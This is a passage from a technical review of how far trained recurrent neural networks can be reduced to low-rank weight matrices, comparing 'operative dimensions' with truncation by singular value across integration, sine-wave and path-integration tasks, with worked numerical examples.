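The optimum holds only for the activities in R. In the three-unit example, the matrix with two operative dimensions makes no error at either sampled state, but it gives no response if unit 1 becomes active, whereas the full network doubles that unit's activity. Language models depend on their samples in a similar way. Wang and colleagues took their sample texts from the Wikipedia collection, on which perplexity rose by 40%. Perplexity more than doubled on a broad collection of web pages, from 7.34 to 15.84. The two collections also differ in other ways, so the choice of samples may not explain the whole gap.

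Parkina and Rakhuba reduce this dependence by adding μ‖W − W′‖² to the error, which penalises changes to the weights. They show that this is equivalent to adding the columns of √μ I to the recorded activations, where I is the identity matrix. In a recurrent network, these columns would be N extra sampling locations, each with a single active unit. When μ is zero, the result is the operative truncation, and as μ grows it approaches truncation by size. In the three-unit example, the top direction switches from q₁ to unit 1 when μ reaches about 0.12. Parkina and Rakhuba report that the penalty improved compressed language models even when data was plentiful.

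The samples also leave part of the reduced matrix undetermined. Parkina and Rakhuba note that several matrices can reach the same minimum error. If the kth singular value of WR is larger than the next, all of these matrices write to the same k directions. But if the sampled activities do not span the whole space, the matrices can differ in how they read activity outside that span. The criterion can therefore identify which directions the network writes to at the sampled states without determining which connections it needs to read from.

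### What a ranking by one step leaves out

Δf measures the effect of a removal over a single step from a state of the full network. A reduced network that runs by itself soon reaches slightly different states. If e is the difference between the two networks' states, r the full network's activity, r̂ the reduced network's activity and W_red its weight matrix, then without noise

τė = −e + (W_red − W)r + W_red(r̂ − r)

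The operative dimensions keep the second term on the right small. The third term, which the ranking does not control, feeds earlier errors back into the network. These errors tend to die out near an attractor but can grow near a saddle, as in the integration network that reached the wrong endpoint.

Compressed language models have the same problem across layers instead of time steps. *AA-SVD* (2026) notes that methods of this type often use the original model's activations and ignore the shift that compressing earlier layers causes. Wang and colleagues partly correct for this shift at high compression by refitting the layers in order, each to the activations that the compressed layers before it produce. A recurrent network uses the same matrix at every time step, so its steps cannot be corrected separately.

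The scaling in step 4 also gives more weight to states with a strong recurrent input. If Wr has length 5 near the end of a trial and 0.5 near the start, the late state counts 100 times as much, because singular vectors depend on squared lengths. Even states that hardly move can get a large weight. At an attractor, the recurrent and external inputs balance the decay term −x, so removing the recurrent input would let the state drift away. Δf is therefore large there, which is appropriate if the task includes holding a choice. But the small differences near the centre that determine the choice can rank low. Consistent with this, Krause and colleagues found that the first few dimensions matter mostly for states late in the trial.

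The criterion also ignores how the network later uses the recurrent input. A strong input along a direction that neither the readout nor the later dynamics use ranks as high as an equally strong input that determines the answer. *Activation- and Influence-Aware Ranks (AIR)* (2026) discusses other compression methods that work backwards from a model's output and score weight components by their influence on it. Qi and colleagues found a related mismatch in language models, where layers whose outputs are easiest to approximate at low rank tend to be more important to the model's overall performance. A small error in Wr is therefore only indirect evidence that a reduced network will work, and the network has to be run to test it.

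### Row dimensions

In the rank-one networks of Mastrogiuseppe and Ostojic, the column direction is the vector m and the row direction is the vector n. To remove a direction a from the row space, Krause and colleagues use

Ŵ = W − (Wa)aᵀ

so that activity along a no longer produces any recurrent input. The shift in the next state is

Δf = (dt/τ) ‖Wa‖ · |aᵀr|

The factor |aᵀr| is the amount of activity along a, and ‖Wa‖ is how strongly W amplifies that direction. The two can favour different directions. The activity is greatest along r itself, but W may amplify some other direction much more, and the maximum is usually a compromise between them. It satisfies

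2g a − WᵀWa = c r, with g = ‖Wa‖²

for some number c. Because g depends on the unknown a, this equation does not give the answer directly. Krause and colleagues find it with a standard optimisation routine, repeated up to N times per location, until Δf falls below 10⁻⁸. This takes up to a minute per location on an ordinary computer, compared with a single multiplication for columns.

Krause and colleagues state that the operative row dimensions lie in the part of the row space that the activity also occupies, which for a full-rank W is the subspace spanned by the activity. They correctly argue that removing any direction perpendicular to this subspace has no effect, since aᵀr is then zero. However, a direction partly outside the subspace can have a larger effect than any direction inside it, so the direction with the largest effect need not lie inside.

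A network of two units is enough to show this. Let W = diag(2, 1) and r = (0, 1), so that all the activity lies along the second axis. Removing a = r deletes the whole recurrent input, (0, 1), and apart from the factor dt/τ the shift is 1. Now tilt a towards unit 1, so that a share u of its squared length lies along the first axis. The squared shift is

(1 + 3u)(1 − u)

The first factor, the amplification, grows with the tilt, while the second, the squared activity along a, shrinks. Their product is largest at u = 1/3, where it equals 4/3. The first operative row dimension is therefore about (0.58, 0.82), or equally (−0.58, 0.82), with a shift of √(4/3) ≈ 1.15. Both vectors lie about 35 degrees from the only direction in which the network is active.

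The vectors a and r can also differ in larger networks. Suppose W is a large random matrix whose entries have variance 1/N, like the starting matrices of Krause and colleagues, and the activity pattern is unrelated to it. The Marchenko–Pastur law gives the distribution of the singular values of such matrices, and for this distribution the equation above has one solution, g = 9/4, with an angle of 30 degrees between a and r. A quarter of the squared length of a is then perpendicular to the activity, and removing a shifts the next state 1.3 times as far as removing r would. If the activity spans ten of 100 dimensions, most of that quarter lies outside the activity subspace. Training relates W to the activity, so the angle in a trained network will be different, but there is no general reason for it to be zero.

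The row dimensions still have to overlap with the activity to have any effect. Krause and colleagues found that the row dimensions align better with the principal components of the activity r, and the column dimensions with those of the state x. The column alignment makes sense because the state is a smoothed sum of the recurrent and external inputs, and the column dimensions are the main directions of the recurrent input. The column and row dimensions have little similarity.

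### Why rows take more dimensions than columns

Because of the tilt, rebuilding the matrix takes more row dimensions than column dimensions. In the two-unit network, the second row dimension must be perpendicular to the first, so it is about (0.82, −0.58). Its shift is 1, nearly as large as the first dimension's. A single activity pattern therefore produces two row dimensions with similar shifts, whereas the column method gives only one, (0, 1).

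The contributions of the two row dimensions to the recurrent input partly cancel. Activity along the first produces (0.94, 0.67), and activity along the second produces (−0.94, 0.33). Together they give the correct input, (0, 1). A reduced network with only the first dimension receives a strong false input to unit 1, and its squared error is 1, the same as with no recurrent weights. The parts of the recurrent input along different column dimensions are perpendicular, so they cannot cancel, and adding one always reduces the error at the sampled states. The cancellation between row dimensions also explains how removing one of them can shift the state by more than the size of the whole recurrent input.

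Krause and colleagues found that each sampling location in the integration network had about ten local row dimensions with a noticeable effect, but only one such column dimension. Combining the local dimensions from 120 locations gives a longer list of directions, many of which matter only together with others.

More generally, no choice of k row dimensions can reproduce the recurrent input at the sampled states better than the first k column dimensions, because a matrix built from k row dimensions has rank at most k, and truncating by column dimensions gives the smallest error of any matrix of rank at most k. This agrees with what Krause and colleagues found, which is that their networks needed more row than column dimensions in both tasks. However, a smaller error at the sampled states does not guarantee better performance.

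In the two-unit example, the direction of the activity would have been a better choice than the first row dimension, because keeping only r reproduces the recurrent input exactly. The number of operative row dimensions can therefore overstate how many patterns of activity a network needs. But the principal components of the activity may not be better in general, because they are computed without W and can leave out a weak pattern that W amplifies strongly. Krause and colleagues also needed more principal components than operative row dimensions to reach the same performance.

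## How few operative dimensions reproduce a trained network

To test whether reduced networks still perform their tasks, Krause and colleagues trained 20 networks of 100 units on context-dependent integration and another 20 on sine-wave generation, each starting from different random weights. They computed each network's operative dimensions from its 120 or 121 sampling locations. They then rebuilt W from the first k dimensions, for every k from 1 to 100, and ran the network without retraining. The input conditions were the same as in training, but the noise in the inputs and units was new.

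The table shows how many dimensions the networks needed for what Krause and colleagues call original performance, alongside the earlier results for truncation by size.

| Task | Units | Singular components, largest first | Operative row dimensions | Operative column dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context-dependent integration | 100 | 88 | 27 | 15 |
| Sine-wave generation | 100 | 86 | 41 | 29 |
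| Sequential MNIST | 200 | more than 175 | not given | 58 |

Truncation by size showed that the networks needed many singular components, either because the tasks require a high-dimensional part of W or because those components point in the wrong directions. These results favour the second explanation. Krause and colleagues found only a weak alignment between the first few operative dimensions and the first few singular components, and nearly right angles between the rest. Two random directions in 100 dimensions are about 85 degrees apart on average, so the two sets of directions are almost unrelated.

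If the operative column dimensions were unrelated to the largest singular components, 15 of them would hold about 15% of the squared weight. The integration networks can therefore work with a small fraction of their squared weight if it lies in the operative dimensions, whereas the example network failed with its 87 largest singular components, which held 99.8%. A matrix with 15 column dimensions also takes less storage, since it can be stored as two tables of 1,500 numbers each instead of 10,000 numbers.

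### What counts as original performance

In the first two tasks, a reduced network passed if its mean squared error was at most four times that of the full network, so its typical error could double. This error is averaged over input conditions, so it can hide a failure in one of them. In the integration task, a network would still pass if its squared error stayed the same in seven of the eight conditions and rose to 25 times its original value in the eighth.

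The number of wrong choices this rule allows depends on the full network's error. Suppose the target is +1 or −1 and the full network's error is 0.01. A trial in which the output has the wrong value half the time has an error of about 2, so the permitted increase of 0.03 allows wrong choices in about 1.5% of trials. If the full network's error were 0.05, the same rule would allow 7.5%.

For sequential MNIST, the threshold was 95% of the full network's accuracy. A network that classifies 94% of the digits correctly could drop to about 89% and still meet the threshold, though its error rate would rise from 6% to almost 11%. The figure of more than 175 singular components is for keeping full accuracy, so the different cutoffs may explain part of the gap between 175 and 58.

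The cutoff matters most when performance improves slowly with rank. In the navigation networks of Hawes and Nolan, for example, five singular components were enough to obtain over 75% of the rewards, but over 99% required at least 224. The counts in the table therefore depend on their thresholds. The counts for operative dimensions in the first two tasks summarise 20 networks each, while 88 and 86 come from one example network per task.

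### Errors over a whole trial

The output of these networks depends on a single direction among 100, so a reduced network could produce the right output while its other activity differed from the original. To check for this, Krause and colleagues also measured the state distance, which is the distance between the states of the full and the reduced network, averaged over the T time steps of a trial:

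(1/T) Σ ‖x_t − x̂_t‖

The distance between the paths of the reduced and full networks was measured without noise, so any difference came from the weights. This distance fell rapidly as operative dimensions were added, until the reduced networks followed nearly the same paths as the full ones.

This result goes beyond the one-step ranking, because an integration trial has 1,400 steps over which errors could build up. Engineers who simplify models of physical systems have the same problem. *Structure-Preserving Galerkin POD Reduced-Order Modeling of Hamiltonian Systems* (2016) cites a condition by Chaturantabut and Sorensen under which errors stay bounded. It uses the logarithmic Lipschitz constant M, which limits how fast two states of the same system can move apart. If the simplification adds an error of at most δ per unit of time, the distance d between the two models obeys

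ḋ ≤ Md + δ

If M is negative, a distance that starts at zero never exceeds δ/|M|. If M is positive, the inequality allows exponential growth.

The networks in these experiments cannot satisfy the condition everywhere. If M were negative at all states, a network with a constant input would always end at the same fixed point, so it could not hold one of two choices or keep oscillating. There is therefore no general guarantee that errors won't build up. One has to run the reduced networks to check, and in these trials errors did not build up.

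The sine-wave trials, however, last only 500 milliseconds and cover at most about three cycles, so they do not show whether a reduced network stays in phase for longer. A frequency error of 1% shifts the output by only 3% of a cycle after three cycles, but by half a cycle after 50.

### Why the first few dimensions can hurt

Adding the first few operative dimensions often made performance worse. Krause and colleagues explain that these dimensions matter mostly late in a trial and cannot sustain the dynamics needed early on.

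A network can do worse with some of its recurrent weights than with none. For example, an integration network without recurrent weights might give an output near 0, for a squared error of about 1 whether the target is +1 or −1. With only the dimensions that hold a choice late in the trial, it might end at +1 every time. The squared error is then 0 on half the trials and 4 on the other half, for an average of 2.

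After this initial rise, performance improved smoothly with rank, without the jumps that truncation by size had produced. However, this curve is an average over 20 networks, so it could look smooth even if individual networks improved in jumps at different ranks.

### Changing the sampled states and the directions

As a control, Krause and colleagues computed operative dimensions from random locations in state space instead of the paths of the full network. At the same rank, these dimensions performed much worse. The formula for column dimensions explains why. If the sampled activities are equally strong in all directions, RRᵀ is proportional to the identity matrix, so (WR)(WR)ᵀ is proportional to WWᵀ. The operative column dimensions are then the writing directions of the singular components, in order of size. Random sampling is therefore close to truncation by size, and the method's advantage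 comes from the states it samples.

The number of locations also matters. Each location supplies one column dimension, so 15 dimensions require at least 15 locations and 29 require at least 29. The integration networks stayed accurate with fewer than 120 locations. The sine-wave networks generally needed more locations than the integration networks and also had to handle the 40 input levels that the locations left out.

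Krause and colleagues then replaced the operative column dimensions with the principal components of the state x, and the networks needed more of them to perform equally well. This is probably because the external inputs also move the state. W does not have to produce activity along the input directions, and the operative column dimensions were nearly perpendicular to them. But when the inputs cause enough variance, the principal components include these directions, which takes up part of the rank.

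### More complex tasks and other kinds of unit

To see how the number of operative dimensions depends on the task, Krause and colleagues trained networks to produce between one and five sine waves at once, with a separate input setting each wave's frequency. They trained five networks for each number of waves. As the number of waves increased, the activity spread over more dimensions and the networks needed more operative dimensions. Some increase is unavoidable in a linear network because each frequency needs two separate dimensions, so five waves need at least ten.

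The number of operative dimensions also rose in integration networks with up to nine sensory inputs and a single output. The rank of W stayed about the same, so the number of operative dimensions followed the dimension of the activity. The number of inputs alone would not have predicted it reliably, because some networks with many inputs have low-dimensional activity, and a few inputs can produce high-dimensional activity in reservoir computing, where only the readout is trained and the recurrent weights stay random. Krause and colleagues leave open whether the approach will work for harder problems in artificial intelligence.

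They also varied the networks, training five of each type on context-dependent integration. One type had trainable biases and starting states. Another also replaced tanh with the ReLU function, which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive values unchanged. The last type also made 80% of the units purely excitatory and 20% purely inhibitory, since most neurons are thought to be one or the other. A small set of operative dimensions was enough in every case. The formula for column dimensions would suggest this result, because the biases cancel when one compares the next states and the formula holds for any function that turns x into r.

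The reduced matrix may not preserve the division into excitatory and inhibitory units. Suppose an excitatory unit acts on two others with strengths 2 and 0. Keeping only the direction (1, −1)/√2 changes these strengths to 1 and −1, so the unit now inhibits one of its targets. The reduced network can therefore reproduce the computation even if the same kinds of cell could not be wired that way.

### The dynamics near slow points

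Researchers often explain trained networks through the linear dynamics near their slow points, so it matters whether these survive the reduction. A small disturbance e near a slow point follows approximately

τė = (−I + WD)e

where D is a diagonal matrix that contains the slope of tanh for each unit. The eigenvalues of −I + WD determine how disturbances change. In an integration network, the eigenvalue for the direction of the line attractor is close to zero, and the others are negative.

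Krause and colleagues compared full and reduced versions of one example network per task. The first few operative dimensions were enough to keep the main eigenvalue and its direction close to the originals. The full matrix was needed to recover the directions in which disturbances fade quickly.

The sampling method helps explain this difference. Suppose two sampled states lie a small distance ε apart along the line attractor, whose direction is b. Their recurrent inputs differ by about εWDb. A reduced matrix that gives the right recurrent input at both states must give the right difference, so it preserves the effect of W along b. The samples contain no such information about directions the network never explores. With 15 column dimensions, at least 85 of the 100 eigenvalues are exactly −1, so disturbances in those directions fade with the time constant τ, however fast they faded in the full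 network.

Krause and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is weakened by linearising both networks at the slow points of the full network, because the reduced network may have its slow points elsewhere.

### How much the activity already implies

Low-dimensional activity limits the number of operative column dimensions even in untrained networks, so a small set should be enough to reproduce a trained network. Krause and colleagues also found such sets at different stages of training, comparing each reduced network with the full network at the same stage. Finding a small set is therefore weak evidence that learning has organised the weights in a special way.

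The limit concerns isolated states, but in the experiments the reduced networks ran by themselves through whole trials, under noise, and passed through states between the sampled ones. The experiments also showed that the networks needed 15 and 29 column dimensions, although fewer than ten dimensions account for over 95% of the variance in the activity. Some directions with very little variance must therefore matter for performance, and the usual measure of the activity's dimension would have underestimated how many dimensions the networks needed.

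### Why 15 is not a minimum

A sufficient set need not be the smallest possible. The networks that Valente and colleagues fitted needed only rank one for a similar context-dependent task and rank two for a delayed match-to-sample task, in which the network compares two stimuli separated by a delay. When they trained networks to recall the Kth most recent of a series of stimuli, the rank of the fitted networks grew linearly with K. Fitting is less constrained than truncation because it adjusts the input weights and can create recurrent weights that the original W does not contain. The count of 15 column dimensions applies to directions within the original W, with the input weights left as trained.

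The description can be even smaller if it does not have to consist of weights. Marraffa, Krause and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks*, looked for curved surfaces in state space that attract the activity, then fitted polynomial equations for the motion along them. For a 100-unit network on the context-dependent task, motion along a single curve reproduced the decision with a normalised error of about 0.03. A sine-wave network from the 2022 study by Krause and colleagues required a two-dimensional surface. At one input level, the reduced model oscillated at 1.92 hertz and the full network at 1.91, although the normalised error of the model's paths was about 0.5.

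A one-dimensional curve can span many dimensions of the surrounding space. The curve (t, t², t³), for instance, does not lie in any plane. The operative dimensions have to cover all the directions through which such a curve bends. In the sine-wave network, the surface also shifts with the input level, which adds more directions. The network can therefore have 29 column dimensions even though its computation has only two variables at any given frequency. The polynomial model describes the motion more simply, but it replaces the network's equations and does not identify the parts of W that produce the motion.

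### Other weights and other solutions

Matrices that write to the same directions can still read from different ones, as Valente and colleagues showed with 512-unit networks of rank one. They trained a network on the context-dependent task, recorded its activity and fitted a second network to the recording. The two networks' connection strengths correlated at only 0.57. The correlation rose to 0.99 when they removed the parts of the reading vectors that could not affect the activity. For the delayed match-to-sample task, it rose from 0.39 to only 0.63, so even the parts that could affect the activity matched less well than in the first task.

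A network can also solve the same task with different activity. In *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) trained 40 networks on context-dependent integration, ten at each of four strengths of the starting weights. All of them developed the familiar solution, with one line of slow points for each context. Qian and Pehlevan then trained new networks with a penalty whenever their activity could linearly predict that of a standard network. These networks also learned the task, but their activity oscillated and they did not use slow points to store the running total. The operative dimensions of 20 standard networks may therefore all describe variants of one solution, and the task alone does not determine the number or directions of these dimensions.

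### Testing whether a set is necessary

Keeping only a set of components tests whether the set is sufficient, and deleting only that set tests whether it is necessary. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports both tests for a 256-unit network trained on modular addition. The network kept its perfect accuracy with only the 32 largest components of its recurrent matrix and the 12 largest of each of its three other matrices. Deleting these components and keeping the rest reduced accuracy to chance, about 0.9%. This second test deleted components from all four matrices at once, so it does not show the effect of deleting the 32 recurrent components alone.

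Krause and colleagues did not report a test that deletes the leading column dimensions, but the result is partly predictable. The deletion would remove almost all the recurrent input at the sampled states, so a task that depends on memory would almost certainly fail. That failure would show that the network needs the set of dimensions as a whole, but not that it needs every dimension in the set.

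Krause and colleagues conclude that the rest of the matrix plays essentially no role in solving the task. Their evidence supports this for the performance of a trained network under the conditions they tested. Connections that have no effect on current performance can still affect later learning, as *Learning reveals invisible structure in low-rank RNNs* shows for linear networks of rank one. Four overlaps among the input, readout and recurrent vectors determine such a network's activity and output. Six other quantities, including the lengths of the vectors, affect only how gradient descent changes it. Two networks with the same four overlaps but different values of the other six responded identically, even to noisy inputs. When both were trained on a new task, the error stopped falling for a while in only one of them.

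## What the small components do under noise and new inputs

Krause and colleagues tested their reduced networks on the same kinds of input as in training. Changing the conditions is a harder test of whether the rest of the matrix does anything. Hawes and Nolan's September 2026 study of navigation agents provides the main evidence that it does. In these agents, small components correct errors in the agent's estimate of its own position, and the corrections matter most at speeds the agent did not encounter in training.

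### Agents that track their own position

The task copies an experiment with mice. An agent moves along a track 200 units long and earns a reward if it stops between positions 95 and 105. At every time step it chooses to stop or go, and after each "go" it moves forward by a random amount. It never observes its position. Its network receives the speed of the last move, a signal that marks a "black box" at each end of the track, and a signal that a reward has arrived. On half of the training trials, it also receives a cue inside the reward zone. On the uncued trials, the agent must work out its position by adding up its speeds, which biologists call path integration.

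Small errors add up in this task. Suppose an agent leaves the box at position 30 and aims for the middle of the reward zone, 70 units away. If it misjudges its speed by 10%, it stops 7 units from the middle and misses the zone, which extends 5 units to either side.

Hawes and Nolan trained the agents by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to increase reward and needs no target output. They trained 162 networks, about half of which learned the task, and concentrated on one representative agent with 512 units. Apart from a constant bias, its activity follows

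r_t = ReLU(Wr_{t−1} + Bu_t)

The trained W had full rank, but its two largest singular values were on average 5.2 times the mean of the others. The writing directions of these two components nearly match the first two principal components of the activity, which trace out the agent's position. Activity along those two directions carried almost no information about speed, while activity along the writing directions of some smaller components carried much more.

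### Truncation at familiar and new speeds

At the training speeds, the agent with only five components earned over 75% of the rewards, but it often stopped again after passing the reward zone. Earning over 99% of the rewards required at least 224 components.

Hawes and Nolan then halved or doubled all speeds. The full network still found the reward zone, so it had not simply learned how long to wait before stopping. At half speed, a network with 128 components earned no rewards on uncued trials because it overshot the zone or never stopped. At double speed, low-rank networks made their first stop too early, and matching the full network's stopping accuracy took more than 128 components. The amount of reward does not always reflect such errors. With eight components, the agent seemed to do better at double speed than at the training speed, even though low-rank networks stopped in the wrong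 places.

Low-rank networks still did well on cued trials, so they could stop in response to a cue. But they no longer had an accurate estimate of position.

A second agent learned to find rewards in a two-dimensional maze. It earned the maximum reward with 64 components, but its route was still inefficient, and its position was harder to read from the two main directions of activity than in the full network. Its route kept getting more efficient and its position easier to read as Hawes and Nolan restored smaller components.

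### Correcting the estimate one step later

To see what the smaller components do, Hawes and Nolan simulated the agent at constant speed, changed the speed for a single step and recorded the activity along w₁ and w₂, the writing directions of the two largest components. A perfect path integrator would move its estimate by exactly the distance travelled. The full network overshot or undershot, depending on the agent's position, then returned to the right value on the next step. When they cut W down to its two largest components just before that next step, the error remained. Keeping four components reduced the error, but matching the full network required more than 224.

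This result depends on the ReLU function. The writing directions of singular components are perpendicular, so deleting the smaller components cannot change the recurrent input along w₁ or w₂ in that step. It can only change the activity that the ReLU produces from the input. For example, suppose a network has two units, w₁ points along (1, 1), and the largest component supplies the input (1, 1). If a smaller component adds (2, −2), the input becomes (3, −1), which still sums to 2. The ReLU turns this into (3, 0), so the activity sums to 3 and extends further along w₁.

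The smaller components can also act through the reading directions of the two largest components, over more than one step. Hawes and Nolan tested this route by rewriting W in the coordinates of its writing directions. The entry in row i and column j is then

sᵢvᵢᵀwⱼ

which measures how strongly component i reads activity along wⱼ. Each of the two largest components had a strong entry on the diagonal, so it fed its own activity back to itself. At half speed, setting either of these entries to zero reduced the reward on uncued trials to nothing, while doing the same to components from the fourth onwards had no effect.

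The researchers then removed the contributions that the two largest components read from the writing directions of the others, starting with the smallest. Each contribution was weak, but uncued reward soon fell to zero as they removed more. When they instead removed the contributions that a smaller component read, the agent still earned over 99% of the reward.

This test does not show whether the corrective activity comes from the smaller components or from the external input, because the input also drives activity along the smaller components' writing directions. Removing the entries therefore blocks some of the speed signal that arrives through the input weights. The truncation just before the correction is better evidence because it deletes the smaller components themselves and leaves the input weights unchanged.

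### How many dimensions the correction needs

Hawes and Nolan conclude that accurate performance and generalisation to new speeds require high-rank connectivity. However, they ranked components by singular value, a method that greatly overstated the rank Krause and colleagues' integration networks needed. The figure of 224 therefore does not show how many operative dimensions the agent needs.

Another of Hawes and Nolan's experiments suggests a much smaller number. At every step, they kept only the first k principal components of the activity, set the others to their average values and fed the result back into the network. With 15 components, the agent earned over 99% of the reward at the training speeds, but it needed more than 35 at new speeds.

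This procedure is closely related to reducing the rank of W. Let P be the matrix that projects activity onto the first k principal components, and μ the average activity. The recurrent input is then

W(Pr + (I − P)μ) = (WP)r + W(I − P)μ

WP has rank at most k and the last term is constant, so the agent was in effect running with a recurrent matrix of rank 15 and a constant extra input. However, the procedure also restricted the activity that reached the output layers. At the training speeds, then, most of the 224 components were probably needed only because of the order of removal.

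The experiment still supports the main finding, since new speeds required more than twice as many dimensions as familiar ones did. It also confirms that a component's variance is a poor measure of its importance. The sixth principal component held 4.1% of the variance, but fixing it at its average reduced uncued reward by 93%.

A direct test would be to compute operative dimensions from states the agent visits at the training speeds, rebuild W from the first k, and run the agent at half, normal and double speed. The researchers would then repeat this with states sampled at the new speeds and just after sudden changes of speed. If a few dozen of the new dimensions restored accuracy, the first set would have failed because its samples missed the relevant states. If accuracy still required hundreds of dimensions with every set of samples, the correction would require high rank. This network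 applies the ReLU after adding the recurrent and external inputs, so the exact formula for column dimensions does not hold, and the researchers would have to measure the effect of removing a dimension numerically or approximate it.

### Noise that averaging hides

Sampling locations matter especially for components that respond to deviations from the usual path. In their two main tasks, Krause and colleagues averaged 20 trials, which removes most of these deviations.

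Consider a single direction in which the network has a negative feedback of −10 and receives a push p from outside:

τẋ = −x − 10x + p

Under a steady push p, the state settles at x = p/11. Without the feedback component, it settles at x = p, which is eleven times as large.

Suppose the push is positive in half of the trials and negative in the other half. Then x is zero on the average path, so the recurrent input −10x is also zero, and the component scores zero in the ranking. A real average over 20 trials retains some noise, with a twentieth of the single-trial variance. The component would be easy to detect by sampling single trials, because its recurrent input in each trial is −10p/11, almost as large as the push.

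*High-dimensional dynamics in low-dimensional networks* (Wan and Rosenbaum, 2025) studied networks with this kind of feedback. Its basic example was a linear network with much weaker random connections and one component of strength −10, whose input and output directions were the same. A steady input in a random direction produced a response more than 11 times as large as an equally strong input along the component's direction did. With fluctuating inputs in all directions, the direction in which activity varied least was almost exactly the component's, and the variance along the component's direction was more than 132 times smaller than along a random one.

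The component with by far the largest singular value therefore wrote to the direction with the least activity. Ranking directions by the variance of their activity would put that direction last, even though its activity is weak because the component suppresses it.

Stability explains why a strong component can have this effect. If a component reads and writes along the same direction, positive feedback above 1 makes the resting state unstable, so a much stronger component has to be negative for the network to stay stable. Wan and Rosenbaum's analysis covers networks that are near a stable equilibrium and whose strong components read from and write to roughly the same subspace. Their model of excitatory and inhibitory neurons in the cortex meets these conditions for suppression. If the read and write subspaces are nearly perpendicular, as in many theoretical models with random vectors, a strong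 component can amplify inputs and produce low-dimensional activity.

Deleting a component can also remove amplification. In the three-unit example, the matrix with two operative dimensions lacks unit 1's connection to itself, which had a strength of 2. If something nudges unit 1 slightly above zero, its state in the full network follows

τẋ = −x + 2 tanh(x)

and grows to about 1.9, where the two terms balance. In the reduced network the equation is τẋ = −x, and the nudge dies out. The full network can therefore store a nudge that the reduced one forgets. If the nudge is a signal, the reduced network has lost a memory. If it is noise, the reduced network is more robust than the original.

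### Aligned and oblique networks

Training can create noise-suppressing feedback without anyone designing it. In *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks* (2024), Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues traced it to the size of the readout weights. For a network with a single output and readout weights y, the size of the output is

|z| = ρ‖y‖‖x‖

where ρ measures how closely the state lines up with the readout weights. The task determines z, and the network cannot make its activity very small, because noise would then disrupt it. Small readout weights therefore require a large ρ, and the main directions of activity line up with the readout. The researchers call these networks aligned. Large readout weights require a small ρ, so most of the activity is nearly perpendicular to the readout, and they call these networks oblique.

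Both kinds of network were trained on five tasks, including context-dependent integration. In a task that required rotating outputs, the first two principal components of the aligned network's activity were enough to reconstruct the output almost perfectly (R² = 0.99). In the oblique network, the first two reconstructed almost none of the output (R² = 0.005), and a good reconstruction required eight. Yet the activity had a similar dimension in both networks, with four principal components explaining 90% of the variance in the aligned network and five in the oblique one. An oblique network's output can therefore come from directions along which its activity varies very little.

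Large readout weights also amplify any noise along the readout direction. In the oblique networks, training added negative feedback along this direction, and the activity fluctuated less there than along random directions, while in the aligned networks it fluctuated more. When the researchers pushed the state of an oblique network along the readout direction, the output jumped but soon returned to its normal course. A push along the main directions of activity had a lasting effect.

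A linear model shows why this feedback takes a long time to learn. With feedback λ along the readout direction, the variance of the output noise is

σ²/(1 − λ)

where σ² is its value without feedback. Feedback of −1 halves the variance, and feedback of −10 reduces it elevenfold. Under gradient descent, (1 − λ)³ grows in proportion to the number of training steps, starting from 1. Reaching −10 therefore takes (11³ − 1)/(2³ − 1) = 190 times as many steps as reaching −1. The network learns to produce the right average output much sooner, so two networks with equally good average outputs can differ in how well they suppress noise.

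Krause and colleagues started with large readout weights and included noise, so their networks could also have developed this feedback. They measured the reduced networks' output error with noise on, which would reveal a large loss of noise suppression. But their threshold allowed the squared error to quadruple. If noise caused 30% of the full network's squared error and that part grew elevenfold, the total would be 0.7 + 0.3 × 11 = 4 times the original, and the reduced network would still pass. Their comparison of paths through state space used no noise, so it could not detect the loss.

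Operative dimensions may also vary more between oblique networks. Schuessler and colleagues found that oblique networks trained on the same task varied more than aligned ones, because the output constrains the rest of the activity less. According to them, standard software starts with large readout weights by default, so many networks researchers analyse may be oblique.

Recordings from monkeys' motor cortex vary in the same way, though less sharply. When two monkeys turned a hand-held pedal, the correlation ρ between activity and the weights that best predicted hand velocity was 0.04 to 0.07. It was 0.17 to 0.23 when monkeys moved a cursor through a brain–computer interface, where experimenters had typically chosen readout weights within the main directions of activity.

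### Networks trained at low rank

*Leveraging Low-Rank and Sparse Recurrent Connectivity for Robust Closed-Loop Control* (Tumma, Lechner and colleagues, 2023) reports that networks trained without small components can cope better with new conditions than networks trained with them. The researchers trained several types of recurrent network to imitate an expert program that played the video game Seaquest. They limited the rank by writing the recurrent weights as the product of two thin matrices and training both. They then let the networks play the original game and five altered versions of it.

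The best networks in the original game had high rank, but in the altered versions low-rank networks did about as well as high-rank ones and in many cases better. The best in the altered versions were low-rank closed-form continuous-time networks, a type of gated network.

Tumma and colleagues explain this through the singular values. If a disturbance e changes the activity, the recurrent input changes by We. For a disturbance of length one in a random direction, the expected squared length of We is

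(s₁² + s₂² + … + s_N²)/N

A 64-unit network whose singular values are all 1 passes on the whole disturbance. If only five are 1 and the rest are zero, it passes on 5/64 of the disturbance's squared length, or about 8%. This helps when the network should ignore the disturbance, but in Hawes and Nolan's task the agent has to use changes in speed, so the same insensitivity could cause errors in its position.

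The two studies also limited rank at different times. Tumma and colleagues limited it before training, so gradient descent could fit the input weights, the output weights and the few available components to each other. Hawes and Nolan deleted components after training, when the remaining ones had already been fitted to work with the deleted ones. Deletion can therefore break a computation that a low-rank network could have learned in another form. The rank-one networks that Valente and colleagues fitted illustrate this.

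Training W as a product of two thin matrices can also lead to a different solution from training it directly. *Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory* (2026) reports that 128-unit networks trained this way, with maximum ranks from 8 to 32, had a much lower effective rank than networks trained without the constraint. The paper attributes this to how gradient descent acts on a product. For a single singular value s = a², a gradient g makes a grow at the rate ga, so s grows at the rate 2gs. Large singular values therefore grow faster than small ones, whereas if s were trained directly, it would grow at the rate g regardless of its size.

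Extra components may also help training even if the finished computation does not need them. In *A ghost mechanism* (2025), full-rank networks learned a simple task up to 100 times faster than rank-one networks. Higher-rank networks were also less likely to get stuck during training, especially at high learning rates. A low-rank solution may therefore exist even when training at low rank fails to find it.

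Training path-integration agents at several fixed ranks would help separate these explanations. If an agent limited to rank 35 from the start could find the reward at half and double speed, the task would not require high rank, even if Hawes and Nolan's agents depend on hundreds of singular components.

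## Three other ways to divide or replace the matrix

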